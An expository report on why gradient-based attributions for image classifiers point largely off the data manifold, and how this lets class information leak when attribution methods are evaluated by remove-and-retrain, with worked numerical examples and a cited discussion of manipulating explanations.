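# Off-manifold components in input perturbations and how they leak class information when models are retrained

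## Attribution vectors, realistic images and evaluation by retraining

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Feature attribution is the part of explainable AI that tries to establish which parts of the picture produced the answer. An attribution method gives every input value a score, and the scores together form a vector of the same size as the image. Nobody knows the right scores in advance, so researchers have to test them indirectly. One test is to subtract the attribution from each image, train a new classifier on the altered images and see how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall is taken as a sign of a better attribution, because subtracting a good one should remove the information a classifier needs.

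The test can fail because an attribution usually points partly in directions in which no realistic picture could vary. Subtracting it then leaves a faint pattern on the image. If this pattern differs between classes, the new classifier can use it, rather than the picture, to identify the class, and accuracy stays high whether or not the picture has lost its content. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) described this failure in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* and attributed it to the "off-manifold component" of the subtracted vector.

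### Images, class scores and attributions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 of them, one per pixel. A colour image of height H and width W has 3·H·W, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, called pixel space. Altering the image moves the point, and the alteration is a vector with one entry per input value.

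For an image x, the classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. These scores are the raw outputs, before softmax turns them into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear score, w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradient ∂S_c/∂x. This gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each input value, so where it is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

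An attribution vector v has one entry for each input value x_i, giving that value's contribution to the score S_c of a chosen class (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). The gradient is the simplest example, and other methods define the contribution differently. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient entry by the input value, v_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the image, each with random noise added. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that the gradient can change sharply between two images that a person could not tell apart.

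*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the image x, and multiplies the average by x − x′. The entries of the result add up exactly to the difference between the score at x and the score at x′. The paper's motivating example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output above its value at the baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2, which gives 1, the whole rise.

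The choice of attribution method matters in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

### The data manifold and its tangent space

Nearly every point in pixel space looks like noise. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that realistic images do not fill a flat region of this space, since the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is not a photograph. Only certain changes to a natural picture produce another natural picture. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the example that one can safely change the colour of the background, but random changes to the pixel values look like noise.

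Realistic images can usually vary in few ways compared with the number of pixels they have. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a set of 698 greyscale images of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. The images are thought to vary in three ways, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. For the MNIST images of the digit 1, which have 784 pixels, the accepted estimates are between 8 and 11 dimensions.

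The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface in pixel space near which realistic images lie. It is an idealisation, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial but supports it. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the estimated dimension varies between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand classes), which fits a collection of separate surfaces better than a single continuous one. The argument about leakage holds in either case, because it depends only on the directions in which a single image can move along its surface.

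Those directions make up the tangent space. In the definition of Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, the tangent space at an image x consists of all directions in which a small step from x ends close to the manifold again. If the manifold has k dimensions, the tangent space is a flat k-dimensional space touching it at x. Any vector of the same size as the image then splits in exactly one way:

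v = v_tangent + v_normal

The first part of v lies in the tangent space, and the second, the off-manifold component, is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of v. Bordt and colleagues measure how closely an attribution aligns with the data manifold by the ratio of the tangent part's length to the full length, ‖v_tangent‖ / ‖v‖, which runs from 0 to 1.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the split into tangent and normal parts. Each image has two pixels, whose values are measured from the average and so can be negative, and the realistic images lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At the image x = (1, 0), the tangent direction is vertical and the normal direction is horizontal. Let the attribution be v = (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1 whose fraction in tangent space is 0.6. Subtracting half of v moves the image to (0.6, −0.3), which is 0.67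 from the origin and so about a third of the radius inside the circle. Subtracting only half of the tangent part moves it to (1, −0.3), which is 1.04 from the origin and so still close to the circle. A short step along the normal therefore moves the image away from the realistic images much faster than a step of the same length along the tangent.

The fraction can sound high even when the off-manifold component is the longer one. In the example, the fraction is 0.6 and the off-manifold component has a length of 0.8. In a real pixel space, a random vector has a much lower fraction. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over all d dimensions, so a share of k/d falls in the tangent space and the fraction is about √(k/d). Bordt and colleagues built a version of MNIST with a known 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional pixel space. A random vector there has a fraction of about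 0.1, so an attribution's fraction must be clearly higher before we can call the attribution related to the data.

### Removing pixels and retraining

When there are no true scores to compare an attribution against, the natural test is to blank the pixels it marks as important and check whether the classifier's score collapses. This requires only one trained model, but the result is ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the blanked images may be unnatural, and that the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like them. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the attribution or in the model, so they derived their method from axioms instead.

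In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked 90% of the input values in ImageNet pictures at random. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% on clean pictures to 0.5% on the blanked ones. A new network trained on pictures blanked in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

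Their remedy, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, makes this retraining part of the test:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution vector for every image, in the training set and the test set alike, and rank the input values of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top-ranked fraction in each image with a fixed value, the mean of the colour channel.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
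5. Repeat for fractions from 10% to 90%, with five training runs at each, and compare the accuracies with those for a random ranking.

The mask is the binary pattern that records which pixels the evaluator removed, and the imputation is the rule for filling them in. A steeper fall in accuracy means a better attribution.

Hooker and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data where they knew which values were informative. Each data point had 16 values. A hidden number determined the class, and only four of the values depended on it, while a much stronger disturbance affected all 16. They deleted values in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early because the linear model had been using those twelve to cancel the disturbance, so a worthless ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75%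 of the values were gone and deletion reached the informative four.

On photographs, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than the random ranking at every fraction of pixels deleted. Deleting the pixels they marked as important reduced the retrained classifier's accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. Either these methods rank pixels very badly, or something other than the remaining image content kept the accuracy high.

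Hooker and colleagues wrote that accuracy might survive a deletion because the deleted values were useless to the model or because other values duplicated them. In the second case, accuracy would fall only once every copy was deleted. They also conceded that the retrained model is not the one the attribution was meant to explain. They did not list the possibility that the deletion itself supplies information about the class.

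### What retraining measures, and what it lets in

Mutual information makes that possibility precise. Written I(A;B), it is the number of bits that knowing A tells about B:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) · log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

Let Y be the result of a fair coin toss and let X₁ be a copy of Y. They are either both heads or both tails, each with probability ½. If X₁ and Y were independent, each of those outcomes would have probability ¼. Each therefore adds ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = ½ to the sum, and I(X₁;Y) is one bit. For a second coin X₂, tossed independently, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1, so I(X₂;Y) is zero.

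Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, use such a pair of coins as a small example of ROAR. The "image" is (X₁, X₂) and its class is Y = X₁. Blanking X₂ leaves one bit of information about the class in the altered image X′, so a retrained classifier can be right every time. Blanking X₁ leaves none, so the classifier can only guess. Song and colleagues therefore treat retrained accuracy as a proxy for the mutual information I(X′;Y), and take lower accuracy as a sign of a better attribution.

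Deleting pixels uses only the ranking in an attribution. With three pixels, the attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) point in different directions, yet after two deletions ROAR has blanked the same two pixels for both. Park and colleagues, who give this example, proposed a benchmark called geometric remove-and-retrain, which instead moves the whole image against the attribution. This attribution shift replaces the image x with x − t·v, where v is the attribution and t sets the strength. Every input value changes in proportion to its score, and none has to go blank. If v is the gradient, a small shift lowers the original model's class score by about t·‖v‖², so the image moves along the direction that the method marks as important.

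Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the new model, but the model also learns any pattern the alteration added. With ROAR, that pattern may be the shape of the mask. With an attribution shift, it is the vector −t·v, whose normal part moves the image off the data manifold, in directions where realistic images vary so little that even a weak pattern stands out. If the pattern depends on the class, the new model can use it, and accuracy no longer measures how much of the original image content survived. Class information leakage is class information that reaches the retrained model through the form of the alteration rather than through the remaining image content. It can occur even in the two-coin example. Suppose the alteration blanks X₁, as it should under a perfect attribution, but also adds 0.1 to X₂ whenever Y = 1. None of the original evidence about the class remains, but X₂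 is now 0 or 1 for one class and 0.1 or 1.1 for the other, so a retrained model can predict the class every time, and I(X′;Y) is back at one bit.

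## Why attribution vectors point partly away from realistic images

An attribution shift can change an image in off-manifold directions only if the attribution has an off-manifold component. Gradient-based attributions practically always have one, and it is usually longer than the on-manifold component. The main cause is that a network learns how its scores should respond to differences that occur among its training images. Its response to other changes, such as a faint speckle that no training image contains, stays largely as it was when training began, and the gradient includes that response too.

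### Weights that training never reaches

A single neuron shows how this happens. It computes w·x, the weighted sum of its input values. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training images. The error depends on w only through w·x, so each step adds some multiple of a training image to w. Suppose that the images have two pixels and that the second pixel is always zero. Each step then adds zero to the second weight, so if that weight starts at −0.5, it stays at −0.5. This doesn't affect predictions on these images, because the weight is always multiplied by zero. But the input gradient of w·x is w, so the attribution still includes the full −0.5.

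Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a network with a hidden layer. Their network computes

N(x) = u₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + u_m·max(w_m·x, 0)

and chooses between two classes by the sign of N(x). The input x has d values and there are m hidden neurons. Neuron i has the input weights w_i, and u_i is the weight on its output. A neuron is active on an image if w_i·x is not negative; otherwise it contributes nothing. The training images lie in a flat subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ is the number of independent directions perpendicular to the data. Take any image x₀ in that subspace, and let k be the number of neurons active on it. (Only in this theorem does k count neurons; elsewhere it is the dimension of the manifold.) The off-manifold component of the gradient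 at x₀ then has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random choice of starting weights.

The proof starts from the derivative of N with respect to w_i, which is u_i·x if the neuron is active and zero if it is not. Training therefore changes w_i only by adding multiples of training images, so the part of w_i perpendicular to the data keeps its starting value. The derivative of N with respect to the image is the sum of u_i·w_i over the active neurons, so its perpendicular part is a sum of k random vectors that training has not changed. Each weight starts as a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each u_i is either 1/√m or −1/√m, so the squared length of this sum is kℓ/(md) on average. The extra factor of 2 in the bound allows for draws that deviate from this average.

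For images the size of MNIST digits, d is 784. If the images occupy a 32-dimensional subspace, ℓ is 752, and if half of the neurons are active, k/m is ½. The bound is then √(½ · 752 / (2 · 784)), or about 0.49, and a typical value is about 0.69. The chance that the starting weights violate the bound is below one in 10²⁰. If the component has length 0.49, a step of length 1 along it changes the score by about 0.49. That step is small compared with the whole image, which has a length of about 28 if the input values are around 1 in size, so a small change that no realistic image would show can change the score noticeably.

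The off-manifold component has a random origin, but it depends on the image only through which neurons are active. Two images that activate the same neurons therefore have exactly the same one.

The theorem's assumptions are narrow. The network has two layers, training changes only the first, there is no regularisation, and the data lie in a linear subspace. Real images satisfy the last condition only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that a linear subspace of 86 dimensions holds 90% of the variance in MNIST, and one of 153 dimensions holds 95%. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, the numbers are 98 and 216. The remaining variance is small but not zero, so training still affects the other directions, though weakly. A curved manifold raises a further difficulty, because a direction perpendicular to the surface at one image may run along it at another. They leave open whether a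 similar theorem holds for curved manifolds.

Their experiments suggest that the effect persists when these assumptions don't hold. They trained all the layers of a five-layer network on seven points along a line in the plane. The boundary between the classes ran close to the line, so a short step perpendicular to the line was enough to change the prediction.

If leftover starting weights cause the off-manifold component, smaller starting weights should shrink it, and Melamed and colleagues proved that they do. When the starting weights have standard deviation β, the component is at most β·√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. Lowering β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings the component below 1/√d, which is 0.036 for an MNIST digit.

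L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. Gradients from the training images counteract this shrinkage in the weight components along the data, but not in the perpendicular components, which after T steps have shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of their starting size. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, halving them takes about 6,900 steps.

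A three-layer network trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions behaved as this account predicts. Smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the class boundary further away in directions perpendicular to the data, but hardly moved it in directions along the data.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that the perpendicular weights go to zero once training has fully converged, and that the effect therefore comes from large initial weights and from stopping after finitely many steps. Melamed and colleagues prove that, without regularisation, these weights do not change during training. Both results can hold if the newer one is about relative size, with the weights along the data growing until the perpendicular weights are negligible in comparison. The difference matters little in practice, since every training run stops after finitely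 many steps.

### How much of an attribution lies off the manifold

Measuring the off-manifold component of an attribution requires knowing the tangent space, which nobody knows for photographs. Bordt and colleagues know it for MNIST32, their version of MNIST, because they generated the images themselves. They first trained a variational autoencoder on the original digits. Its encoder network compresses each image into ten numbers, and its decoder network turns those numbers back into an image. They then drew new sets of ten numbers at random, decoded each set into an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and labeled the images with an auxiliary classifier. Slightly changing one of the ten numbers moves the image in a tangent direction, so the decoder's derivatives with respect to the ten numbers span the tangent space.

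On these images they trained a small convolutional network to over 99% test accuracy and compared its attributions with the random baseline of √(k/d). They also trained a second network adversarially, on images altered during training to mislead it. The last column of the table is calculated from the fraction f as √(1 − f²).

| Vector on MNIST32 | Mean fraction in tangent space | Off-manifold component as a share of full length |
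|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, standard model | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Input × Gradient, standard model | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Gradient, adversarially trained model | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The standard gradient is three times as well aligned with the tangent space as a random vector, but its off-manifold component still has 95% of the gradient's full length. About 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in the 10 tangent directions, and the other 90% is spread over the 1,014 normal directions. On average, a tangent direction therefore accounts for about eleven times as much squared length as a normal direction, but there are so many normal directions that together they account for most of the total.

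The problem should therefore get worse at higher resolution, because the number of pixels grows while the number of ways the image can vary does not. Bordt and colleagues tested this by enlarging the MNIST32 images to 256 × 256 pixels, which leaves the manifold at 10 dimensions but lowers the random baseline to 0.012. The fraction fell for all four attribution methods.

On all six of their datasets, which included chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the raw gradient was better aligned than chance but less aligned than the other three methods. Input × Gradient was best aligned on MNIST32 and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad was best aligned on handwritten letters and both medical datasets. They also repeated the MNIST32 procedure ten times, from training the autoencoder onwards, and found the same order of methods in nine of the ten runs.

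The off-manifold part looks like scattered spots of positive and negative scores. In a small user study, Bordt and colleagues showed students the two parts of an attribution side by side, 600 times in all, and asked which was more structured. The students chose the tangent part 580 times and the off-manifold part never. A classifier might still detect structure in the off-manifold part that people don't see.

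*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports lower values for two face-recognition networks on 64 × 64 pixel images. The paper estimated the tangent space with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on very large collections of images. On average, the component of the input gradient in the tangent space was about 0.15 times as long as the full gradient for one network and 0.18 times for the other, barely above the value for random vectors. The off-manifold component was therefore more than 98% as long as the full gradient. These results are not directly comparable with those for MNIST32, because the images and the method of finding the manifold differ, but they provide no evidence that more realistic images or larger networks remove the problem.

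### Why accurate models can have misaligned gradients

A network's gradient can become less aligned with realistic changes to an image as training continues. On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues found that an untrained network's gradient was no better aligned than a random vector. The fraction of the gradient in tangent space rose quickly in the early steps of training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided the decline. The researchers also trained a network on randomly assigned labels, and concluded that networks learn some properties of the manifold from the images alone.

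They also proved that even perfect accuracy on new images does not guarantee alignment. An example with two pixels illustrates this. Let the realistic images form the outline of a square centred on the origin, and let the class be "left" or "right" according to the sign of the horizontal coordinate, with a small gap between the classes. The best classifier uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its gradient is horizontal everywhere. The gradient is therefore tangent to the top and bottom edges, where the fraction in tangent space is 1, and perpendicular to the left and right edges, where the fraction is 0. The classifier never makes a mistake, but for half of the images its gradient points straight off the manifold.

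The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions above one. For each, there is a curved manifold on which the classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes has zero test error, but its gradient lies in the tangent space for just under half of the images and is perpendicular to it for nearly another half. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that the alignment of the gradients stayed about the same among face-recognition networks of differing accuracy.

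The square also shows a second source of off-manifold components. On its right-hand edge, the classifier correctly depends on horizontal position, because that distinguishes the classes, but the horizontal direction points off the surface there. This component does not come from leftover starting weights, so making the starting weights smaller would not remove it.

### Changing an explanation without changing the predictions

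If the data do not determine the gradient's off-manifold component, someone who controls the model can choose it. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target attribution scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size. They showed that another classifier exists that gives the same output everywhere on the data manifold, but whose gradient differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most k/d, where k is the dimension of the manifold. For MNIST32, this bound is about 0.01. The outputs on the manifold determine only how the score changes along it, so they fix k directions of the gradient and leave d − k free. Unlike the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the proof covers curved manifolds.

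They illustrate this with a credit model that scores applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its gradient reveals the discrimination. Suppose the bank adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times the income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Anyone who reads these weights as an explanation will conclude that the model depends on income and tax, and hardly at all on gender.

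For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained the altered model on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 to match the original's outputs while producing attributions in the shape of the number 42. The altered models' attributions closely resembled the target on test images too, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered model could change the Gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients attributions together. When they kept only the tangent part of each attribution, the original and altered models' attributions looked alike again, so the manipulation was mainly off the manifold.

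Suppose an evaluator tests the attribution shift by retraining, once with attributions from the original model and once with attributions from the altered one. The two models classify the images almost identically, but the first shift subtracts an ordinary attribution from each image and the second subtracts one that depicts the number 42. If the retrained accuracies differ, the difference cannot come from how the two models classify realistic images.

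### Off-manifold robustness

Some models do have gradients that lie close to the tangent space. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) identifies the condition for this, called off-manifold robustness. Its definition uses two averages. The first is the average squared change in the model's output f when a small amount of random noise u is added to the image x. The second is the average squared change when only the part of u perpendicular to the tangent space is added. The model is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if the second average is at most ρ times the first. A small ρ means that little of the model's sensitivity to noise comes from directions off the manifold.

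For very small noise, this is the same condition as having a gradient near the tangent space. The output then changes by about ∇f·u, where ∇f is the gradient. If every entry of u has variance σ², the average square of this change is σ²·‖∇f‖². With only the perpendicular part of the noise it is σ²·‖∇f_normal‖². The ratio of the two is

ρ = ‖∇f_normal‖² / ‖∇f‖² = 1 − (fraction in tangent space)²

The standard model on MNIST32 has a fraction of 0.31 and therefore a ρ of about 0.90. The adversarially trained model has a fraction of 0.68, which gives a ρ of about 0.54. For larger noise the equality becomes approximate, because the surface may curve back towards the altered image.

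It is less obvious why robust training should have this effect, because its usual forms treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues explain it using a training objective that adds a penalty on ‖∇f‖² to the classification error. This squared length is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. Reducing the tangent part lowers accuracy, because it makes the model less responsive to the differences that separate the classes. Training therefore removes the normal part first, since doing so does not increase the classification error on the training images. L2 regularisation does the same to the perpendicular weights in the two-layer network. The argument assumes that a model can adjust the two parts independently, but the square shows that it sometimes cannot, because on the left and right edges the normal part of the gradient is what separates the classes. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge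 that they have no rigorous proof and rely on experiments.

The experiments used networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods at increasing strength, and an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. All three methods produced the same sequence. With little or no regularisation, the models were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As regularisation grew, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about constant. In this middle range the models were still accurate, and their gradients came to look like the objects in the pictures. With still stronger regularisation, the models lost sensitivity along the manifold as well, and accuracy fell steeply.

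Their result agrees with the high fraction of the adversarially trained network on MNIST32, but it is harder to reconcile with newer measurements on faces. Peng and colleagues continued training a network with an added reward for aligned gradients. The mean fraction rose from 0.175 to 0.253, 0.339 and 0.406 in successive versions, while test accuracy fell from the start, from 96.5% to 94.9%, 93.8% and 91.8%. A robustness penalty reduces the model's sensitivity, whereas this reward acts directly on the angle of the gradient. The manifold in the face study was also learned from pictures of every kind. Nobody has yet compared the two interventions on the same data, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a network must lose to have well-aligned gradients.

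An attribution can lie in the tangent space and still be poor. The tangent space includes every realistic change to an image, and many of these, such as a different background behind a cat, are irrelevant to the class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, which is independent of the class. They proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier respond only to the signal. To test whether robust training has this effect, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for an adversarially trained network.

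### Is the off-manifold part an error?

All measurements on real images depend on an estimated manifold, and errors in the estimate can change the results. The builder of an autoencoder chooses how many numbers it can use to represent an image. If there are too few, the estimated tangent space lacks some directions in which real images vary, so legitimate parts of an attribution are classed as off-manifold. With too many, even noise has a high on-manifold fraction, and this fraction reaches 1 for every vector when there are as many numbers as pixels. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best image generators of this type need nearly that many, which makes them useless for this measurement. For CIFAR-10 and the medical images, they instead passed the real images through a smaller autoencoder and studied a classifier of the simplified images.

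The alternative is to fit a flat surface through an image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This worked for Anders and colleagues on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but CIFAR-10 images lie too far apart. For those they needed an autoencoder and about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they describe ImageNet as still a challenge. The exact figures for photographs are therefore less reliable than those for MNIST32, where the manifold is known by construction. The broad finding is more secure, because the fractions are low on MNIST32 too.

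One could also accept that the off-manifold part is large but object that this is not a fault, because an attribution is supposed to describe the model. If a faint speckle would change the model's score, a gradient with a component along that speckle is correct. Bordt and colleagues reply that an explanation has to relate to the data as well as to the model, and that parts without any meaningful relation to the data do not explain anything, "even if they were highly salient to the model". This is a view about what explanations are for, and someone who wants to find a model's weaknesses could reasonably reject it. The square also supports the objection, since on two of its edges a correct explanation consists entirely of the off-manifold component.

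Recent work on language models is also evidence that this part is more than noise. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal states of such models, which are the long lists of numbers that a network computes for each word as it processes a text. These states also lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The researchers examined a tool that translates an internal state into words using the average derivative of the network's later states with respect to that state. Removing the normal part of this derivative made the tool substantially worse, although they had expected the tangent part to matter most. They concluded that the normal part is highly informative.

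Part of the reason is specific to averaging. Tangent directions differ from one state to the next and increasingly cancel in the later layers, which does not happen in the attribution for a single image. Mackey and colleagues also argue that off-manifold behaviour in trained networks is not arbitrary, because the network's limited capacity, the regularisation and the training procedure all shape it, even though the data do not determine it. However, they confirmed that it can be manipulated by altering a model so that the tool's output changed while the model's own outputs stayed nearly the same.

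Anders and colleagues consider the off-manifold component essentially random, because training does not determine it, while Mackey and colleagues consider it an informative product of training. Evaluation by retraining has a problem under both views, because subtracting even a perfectly accurate attribution leaves the image with an off-manifold component. If anything, a component that carries information about the model's decision is more likely to differ between classes than a random one.

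## How a shift along the attribution writes the class into the image

An attribution method explains one class score at a time, so the vector it returns depends on the class as well as the image. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if it can return different vectors for the same image when explaining different classes. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both fit this definition. An evaluator who explains every image for its own class therefore subtracts a different kind of vector from the gazelles than from the fireboats. If these vectors differ off the manifold, the images of each class gain a distinct off-manifold component.

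Park and colleagues describe this leak in words, as the result of high mutual information between the vector v and the altered image x̃ = x − t·v. The derivations and numerical examples below are original to this report unless credited to a named work.

A linear classifier shows where class-specific marks can come from. Its score for class c is S_c = w_c·x, so the gradient for that class is w_c for every image. As in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the part of w_c perpendicular to the data keeps its random starting value. Each class has its own starting weights, and two random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular. Subtracting w_c from every image of class c therefore adds the same off-manifold pattern to all of them, and this pattern is clearly different for each class.

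In a network with a hidden layer, the class that the evaluator asks about determines how much each active neuron's starting weights contribute to the off-manifold component. The marks therefore still differ between classes, but now also vary from image to image.

### The leak in two pixels

Suppose each image has two values, x₁ and x₂, and its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The value x₁ is y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while x₂ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and is independent of the class. Realistic images therefore lie close to the x₁ axis, which represents the data manifold, and x₂ measures the distance from it.

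Suppose that the first model's score for class y is y·(x₁ + 0.1·x₂), where the small weight on x₂ is left over from the start of training. The gradient of that score is the attribution

v = y·(1, 0.1)

The attribution points almost exactly in the direction that separates the classes, and its off-manifold component is only about 10% as long as the full attribution. Its fraction in tangent space is 0.995, far above the fractions measured for real networks.

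After a shift of strength t, the altered image is

x̃₁ = (1 − t)·y + noise of 0.5

x̃₂ = −0.1·t·y + noise of 0.05

The centres of the two classes move towards each other along the manifold and apart across it. For two equally common classes with the same normal noise, the accuracy of the best possible classifier depends only on how far each centre lies from the midpoint, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Here that distance is 2·(1 − t) along x₁ and 2·t along x₂. The two combine by Pythagoras' theorem, which gives an accuracy of

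Φ(2·√((1 − t)² + t²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. A classifier that sees only x₁ reaches Φ(2·|1 − t|).

| Strength t | Best accuracy from both values | Best accuracy from x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 94.3% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

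At t = 1 the shift has removed everything that x₁ said about the class, which is what a perfect attribution should achieve. The retrained classifier nevertheless does as well as it did on the original images, because it has switched to x₂. The best rule at strength t chooses the class by the sign of 4·(1 − t)·x̃₁ − 40·t·x̃₂. This rule ignores x₂ at t = 0 and ignores x₁ at t = 1. The lowest accuracy at any strength is 92.1%, so an evaluator would conclude that the attribution had found little of importance. (Past t = 1 the classes also separate again along x₁, having changed sides.)

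The mark is strong because x₂ hardly varies in real images, so a displacement of 0.1 is two standard deviations of x₂. If x₂ varied as much as x₁, the same displacement would be a fifth of a standard deviation, and x₂ alone would give an accuracy of 57.9%. A class-dependent shift along the manifold can therefore also leak class information, but it must be much larger to leak as much.

With many off-manifold directions, the displacement in each can be even smaller. If the noise in m directions is independent and the shift moves each class centre by the same fraction r of a standard deviation in each direction, the combined distance is r·√m standard deviations. The MNIST32 images have 1,014 normal directions, so r = 0.063 is enough for 97.7% accuracy. No single pixel would look unusual, and a person comparing two altered images would not notice the shift.

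### Subtracting the same vector from every image

An off-manifold displacement does not reveal the class if it is the same for every image. As a control, we can subtract (1, 0.1) from every image, regardless of class. At t = 1, the centre of class +1 moves from (1, 0) to (0, −0.1), and the centre of class −1 moves from (−1, 0) to (−2, −0.1). Every image now lies off the original manifold by the same amount, so x₂ still contains no information about the class. The retrained classifier's threshold on x₁ moves from 0 to −1, and its accuracy stays at 97.7%.

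The control leaks no class information, but it also removes no information from the images, since adding the vector back undoes a constant shift. This limits how well we can avoid the leak by explaining the same class for every image. Jethani and colleagues recommend a fixed class for a different purpose, such as finding which parts of a molecule stop a bacterium from growing. In a linear model, a fixed class gives exactly this control, so the test measures nothing. In a deep network, the gradient for a fixed class still changes with the image, so the shift can remove information, but its off-manifold component can again differ between classes.

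### Attributions for the true label

The vector y·(1, 0.1) depends on the true class, which the evaluator knows from the dataset but which cannot always be determined from the image. Subtracting the vector therefore adds class information that the image did not contain. With the off-manifold entry doubled to 0.2, for example, a retrained model can reach an accuracy of Φ(4), or more than 99.99%, from x₂ alone at t = 1, whereas no classifier could exceed 97.7% on the original images.

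The same thing happened on a large scale in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained networks on ImageNet pictures that they had altered to mislead the network, using

x + ε·sign(∇J)

where J is the classification error for the true label and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The error rises when the score of the true class falls, so this is close to an attribution shift that keeps only the signs of the entries. The change was small, between 2 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

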